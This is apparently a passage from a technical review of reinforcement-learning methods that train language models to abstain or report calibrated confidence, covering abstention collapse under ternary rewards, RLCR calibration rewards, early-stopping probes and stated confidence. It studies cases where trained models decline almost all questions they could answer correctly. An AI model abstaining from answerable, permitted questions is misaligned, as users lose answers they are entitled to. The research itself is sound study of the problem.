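If each question had its own parameter, the policy would settle on the right decision for nearly all of them. With shared parameters, the hard questions lower the log-odds of answering every question. The model can recover by learning to give more weight to its confidence signal, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight needed.

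The reward curve improves steadily while the model answers fewer and fewer questions. Average reward starts below zero and rises towards it, with its distance from zero shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps. *KARL*'s Llama run, which ended in complete abstention, met at least the first condition at the start.

GRPO also changes the threshold. As noted earlier, once nearly every rollout abstains, training on average makes a lone answer more likely if it has more than a 50% chance of being right, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%. When the chance of being right is between 50% and 82%, GRPO makes answers less likely while they are common but more likely once they are rare, so the model should settle at roughly one answer per group. How often it answers these questions then depends more on the group size than on the penalty.

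Che and colleagues checked part of this by training a four-parameter decision rule on top of a frozen language model. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which GRPO's behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

### A model that stopped answering questions it knew

They then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with a penalty of 4.5 for errors. The model's estimated accuracy was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest, so its average accuracy was far below the 82% threshold. The restriction on the first token described earlier let them read the exact probability of an answer. They used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion of the threshold did not arise.

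The test used 500 separate questions that the model could answer. In each of three runs, the median probability that the model would answer a question fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. Yet when Che and colleagues forced the model to answer, 94% to 97% of its answers were correct throughout training, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

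A control isolated the cause by repeating each run with the same random choices but without the reward updates from the hard questions. It kept the KL anchor for those questions. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. At the end of the original runs, the reward gradient was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ on a fixed set of questions. In the control, the reward gradient had a size of 108.

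Qwen2.5-7B behaved differently in the long run. Its median probability of answering started at about 0.56, fell to about 0.0001 by step 10 and stayed near there for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900 and ended at 1.0. The mean ended at 0.65, so the model still declined about a third of the time on questions it could answer. The control's median rose to 0.93 within ten steps and then to 1.0. Che and colleagues ran the larger model only once, so the timing of the recovery is uncertain.

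These experiments show that the collapse can happen quickly in a real language model, but the researchers designed the training mixture to produce it. They point out that other successful runs with ternary rewards used a penalty of 1, and that training data with retrieved documents may not meet the first condition. The results of Wei and colleagues fit this explanation. Before RL, more than half of the models' answers were correct with documents and fewer than half without them, and abstention rose less with documents.

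### The same factor when abstention is rare

Che and colleagues analyse only the collapse into abstaining. A direct inference is that the same factor, σ′(v), also slows learning when the model almost never abstains, because it has the same value whichever of the two behaviours is rare. In a model that abstains 0.03% of the time, σ′(v) is 0.0003.

The formula also suggests that a rare abstention stays rare mainly because the push towards it is so small at the start, rather than because of the anchor. On a question that the model always gets wrong, with r_abs at −0.25 and an anchor weight of 0.04, abstaining earns 0.75 more than answering. The reward and the anchor therefore balance only after the log-odds of abstaining have risen by 0.75/0.04, or about 19, from −8.1 to 10.6. At that point the model would almost always abstain, even with the anchor in place.

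The run with the smaller model shows how other questions can overcome that difficulty. The model's initial probability of abstaining was below about 0.05% on at least half of the 500 test questions, yet abstention became almost certain within ten steps. The control shows that the increase came from the hard questions, on which the model presumably abstained more often, and that abstention spread from them indiscriminately.

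### Training the report instead of the choice

Che and colleagues propose making the model give an answer and a confidence every time, and applying the abstention threshold only after training. With the Brier score as the reward, the expected gradient with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If the model reports 0.95 on a question it gets right 30% of the time, the gradient is −1.3. No factor like σ′(v) shrinks this gradient, so it is small only when the reported confidence is close to the model's actual accuracy.

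They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, a model that reports its true accuracy p earns p² on average, so raising accuracy from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001. If correctness has twice the weight, the average is p + p², and the same improvement adds about 0.01. They also warn against switching off the Brier score when the reported confidence is below the threshold, even though the software will withhold those answers. In one simulation with a threshold of 0.750, switching it off made the learned confidence settle at 0.7499 instead of the true probability.

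In another simulation, with a penalty of 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions and earned 0.199 per question. After 10,000 steps, the policy that learned by choosing whether to abstain answered no questions, while the policy that learned to report its confidence answered 44.2% and earned 0.194 per question.

The language models improved too. Among questions each model could usually answer, the share with a reported confidence above 82% rose from 47% to between 78% and 81% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 42% to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69% during the same training. A small linear layer calculated these confidences from each model's internal state after it had processed the question. The models did not write the confidences themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would learn to do so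 as easily.

### Written confidence after reasoning

Damani and colleagues tested written confidence with their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyses what might be wrong with the answer, and then writes its confidence as a number. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* announced the method's presentation at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

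They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions, both from another third, and neither from the rest, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used GRPO with 32 rollouts per question, leaving out the KL anchor and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

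The table compares RLCR with several alternatives. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Training | Correct, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Correct, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
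|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Binary reward, then Brier score on the confidence | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

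RLCR made confidence far more accurate with almost no loss in correct answers. On the other datasets, training with the binary reward worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the error. Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding an analysis to the model trained with the binary reward reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

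The row for abstention is not a fair test of abstaining, because the test prompt forbade the model to abstain so that its confidence could be compared with that of the other models. In training, the model had earned 0.5 for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used RLCR's confidences to choose among several sampled answers, but did not test a threshold for withholding answers. An AUROC of 0.69 suggests that a threshold would remove more wrong answers than right ones, but would still sort many answers incorrectly. Because the calibration error was 0.21 on other datasets, a developer should set the threshold using questions like those the model will face.

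On mathematics, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with nearly the same accuracy as the binary reward. Supervised training on 500 examples before RLCR lowered the error to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

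### Stopping when success looks unlikely

A confidence reported at the end of a response comes too late to save the compute spent on a long, failed attempt. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of success while the model is still writing. They stop the response once that estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

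The estimate comes from a small two-layer network that reads the language model's internal state at each token. The network is trained on the language model's finished responses, each labeled correct or wrong. Every token gets the label of its response, so the network learns to predict from each token whether the full response will be correct. The language model itself does not change and never has to sample an abstention.

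They prove that with a perfect estimate, this rule never earns less on average than answering everything. But it can earn less than a rule that waits if responses that start badly often recover. It also cannot improve the model's answers.

They tested it on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. On OlympiadBench, which contains competition problems, Phi-3-mini normally gets 16% right. When the rule stopped 90% of its responses, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best rule applied before the response began. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, while the best competing method reached 75%. These settings are very cautious. Phi-3-mini's remaining correct answers covered only about 6% of all the problems, so the rule had discarded more than half of the answers the model would have got right.

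A network trained on grade-school problems worked nearly as well on the competition problems as one trained on them directly, which suggests that the first network had learned something general about failing attempts. One competing method used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model tokens for abstaining, and often did little better than answering everything. That method did not involve RL, so its results are weak evidence about the ternary rewards described earlier. Using such a network requires access to the model's internal state, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack.

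### Confidence and willingness to commit

A model's stated confidence may not measure its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate, later step that the models had not been told about when they gave their ratings, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC.

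Part of this difference could come from a threshold rule alone. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a fixed level, confidence predicts abstention perfectly, even if it contains only imperfect information about correctness. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that answer-token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance.

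Like reported confidence, the models' sampled choices to abstain were a poor guide to correctness. The models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but only by 3 to 26 percentage points.

None of this work trained the models to report accurate confidences. RLCR does, using a reward that depends on whether the answer is correct, and AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after training with a binary reward. This only partly answers the question Kumaran leaves open, whether training can tie the model's internal state more closely to correctness, because RLCR did not examine that state.

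Developers who can read a model's token probabilities can use those instead of its stated confidence. In the models that did not reason first, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In the reasoning models, stated confidence was better in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because a reasoning model has usually chosen its answer before it writes the final token.

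### When every report is the same

A model may also explore too little when it reports a confidence. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. If all the rollouts for a question report 100, the Brier score provides no evidence that a lower number would have earned more. Che and colleagues acknowledge that a vanishing factor returns when the confidence is a sampled token. They consider it harmless because language models start out overconfident and so don't get stuck at zero, but this doesn't rule out a model getting stuck at 100.

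Unlike a choice between answering and abstaining, a reported confidence can change in small steps. On a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.70 for reporting 100% and 0.63 for reporting 95%. RL can therefore reinforce a small reduction in the reported confidence, then a larger one, before the model ever samples 30%. On HotpotQA, the confidences reported after RLCR training covered the whole range, with many between 40% and 80%, while nearly all of those reported after training with a binary reward were above 90%.

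The starting model still matters. Damani and colleagues also applied the Brier score to a model already trained with a binary reward, but only to its analysis and confidence. Its calibration error fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. Its Brier score was 0.24, about what it would have earned by reporting its average accuracy, 62%, for every answer. Training seems to have lowered all the confidences together without teaching the model which answers to doubt. Damani and colleagues suggest that the earlier RL may have made the model's responses less varied. If so, it would be better to train confidence alongside accuracy from the start, or to calculate it with a separate layer, as Che and colleagues did.

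### Explaining what is missing

Applying a threshold to the model's reported confidence can replace a bad answer with "I don't know", but it cannot explain why a problem is unanswerable, for example because it never defines a variable y. *Abstain-R1* rewarded that kind of explanation directly, whereas the Brier score rewards only the reported confidence.

RLCR's written analysis is a partial substitute, since the software could show it to the user instead of the withheld answer. But on mathematics, the analyses were mostly generic and seldom referred to particular steps, which is why Damani and colleagues added the 500 supervised examples. To test whether the analyses held useful information, they also trained classifiers to predict from the responses whether the answers were correct. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier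 did about as well without them.

Another option is to send low-confidence questions back to the model with a prompt asking what information is missing. The *Abstain-R1* experiments showed that examples in the prompt can get even a small model to give such explanations without extra training. No experiment described here combines such a prompt with a confidence threshold. The model would also have to report low confidence on questions with no answer. A developer could encourage this by including such questions in training, where any answer to them counts as wrong and the best confidence to report is 0.
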